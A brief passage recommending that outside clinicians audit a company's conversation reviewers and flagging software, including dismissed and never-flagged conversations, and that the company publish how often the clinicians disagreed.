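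Reviewers can meet the time limit and still make wrong decisions, so outside clinicians should regrade a random sample of conversations each month, including ones the reviewers dismissed, and the company should publish how often the clinicians disagreed. The clinicians should also read some conversations that the software never flagged, because the guaranteed time limit only starts once the software flags a user.
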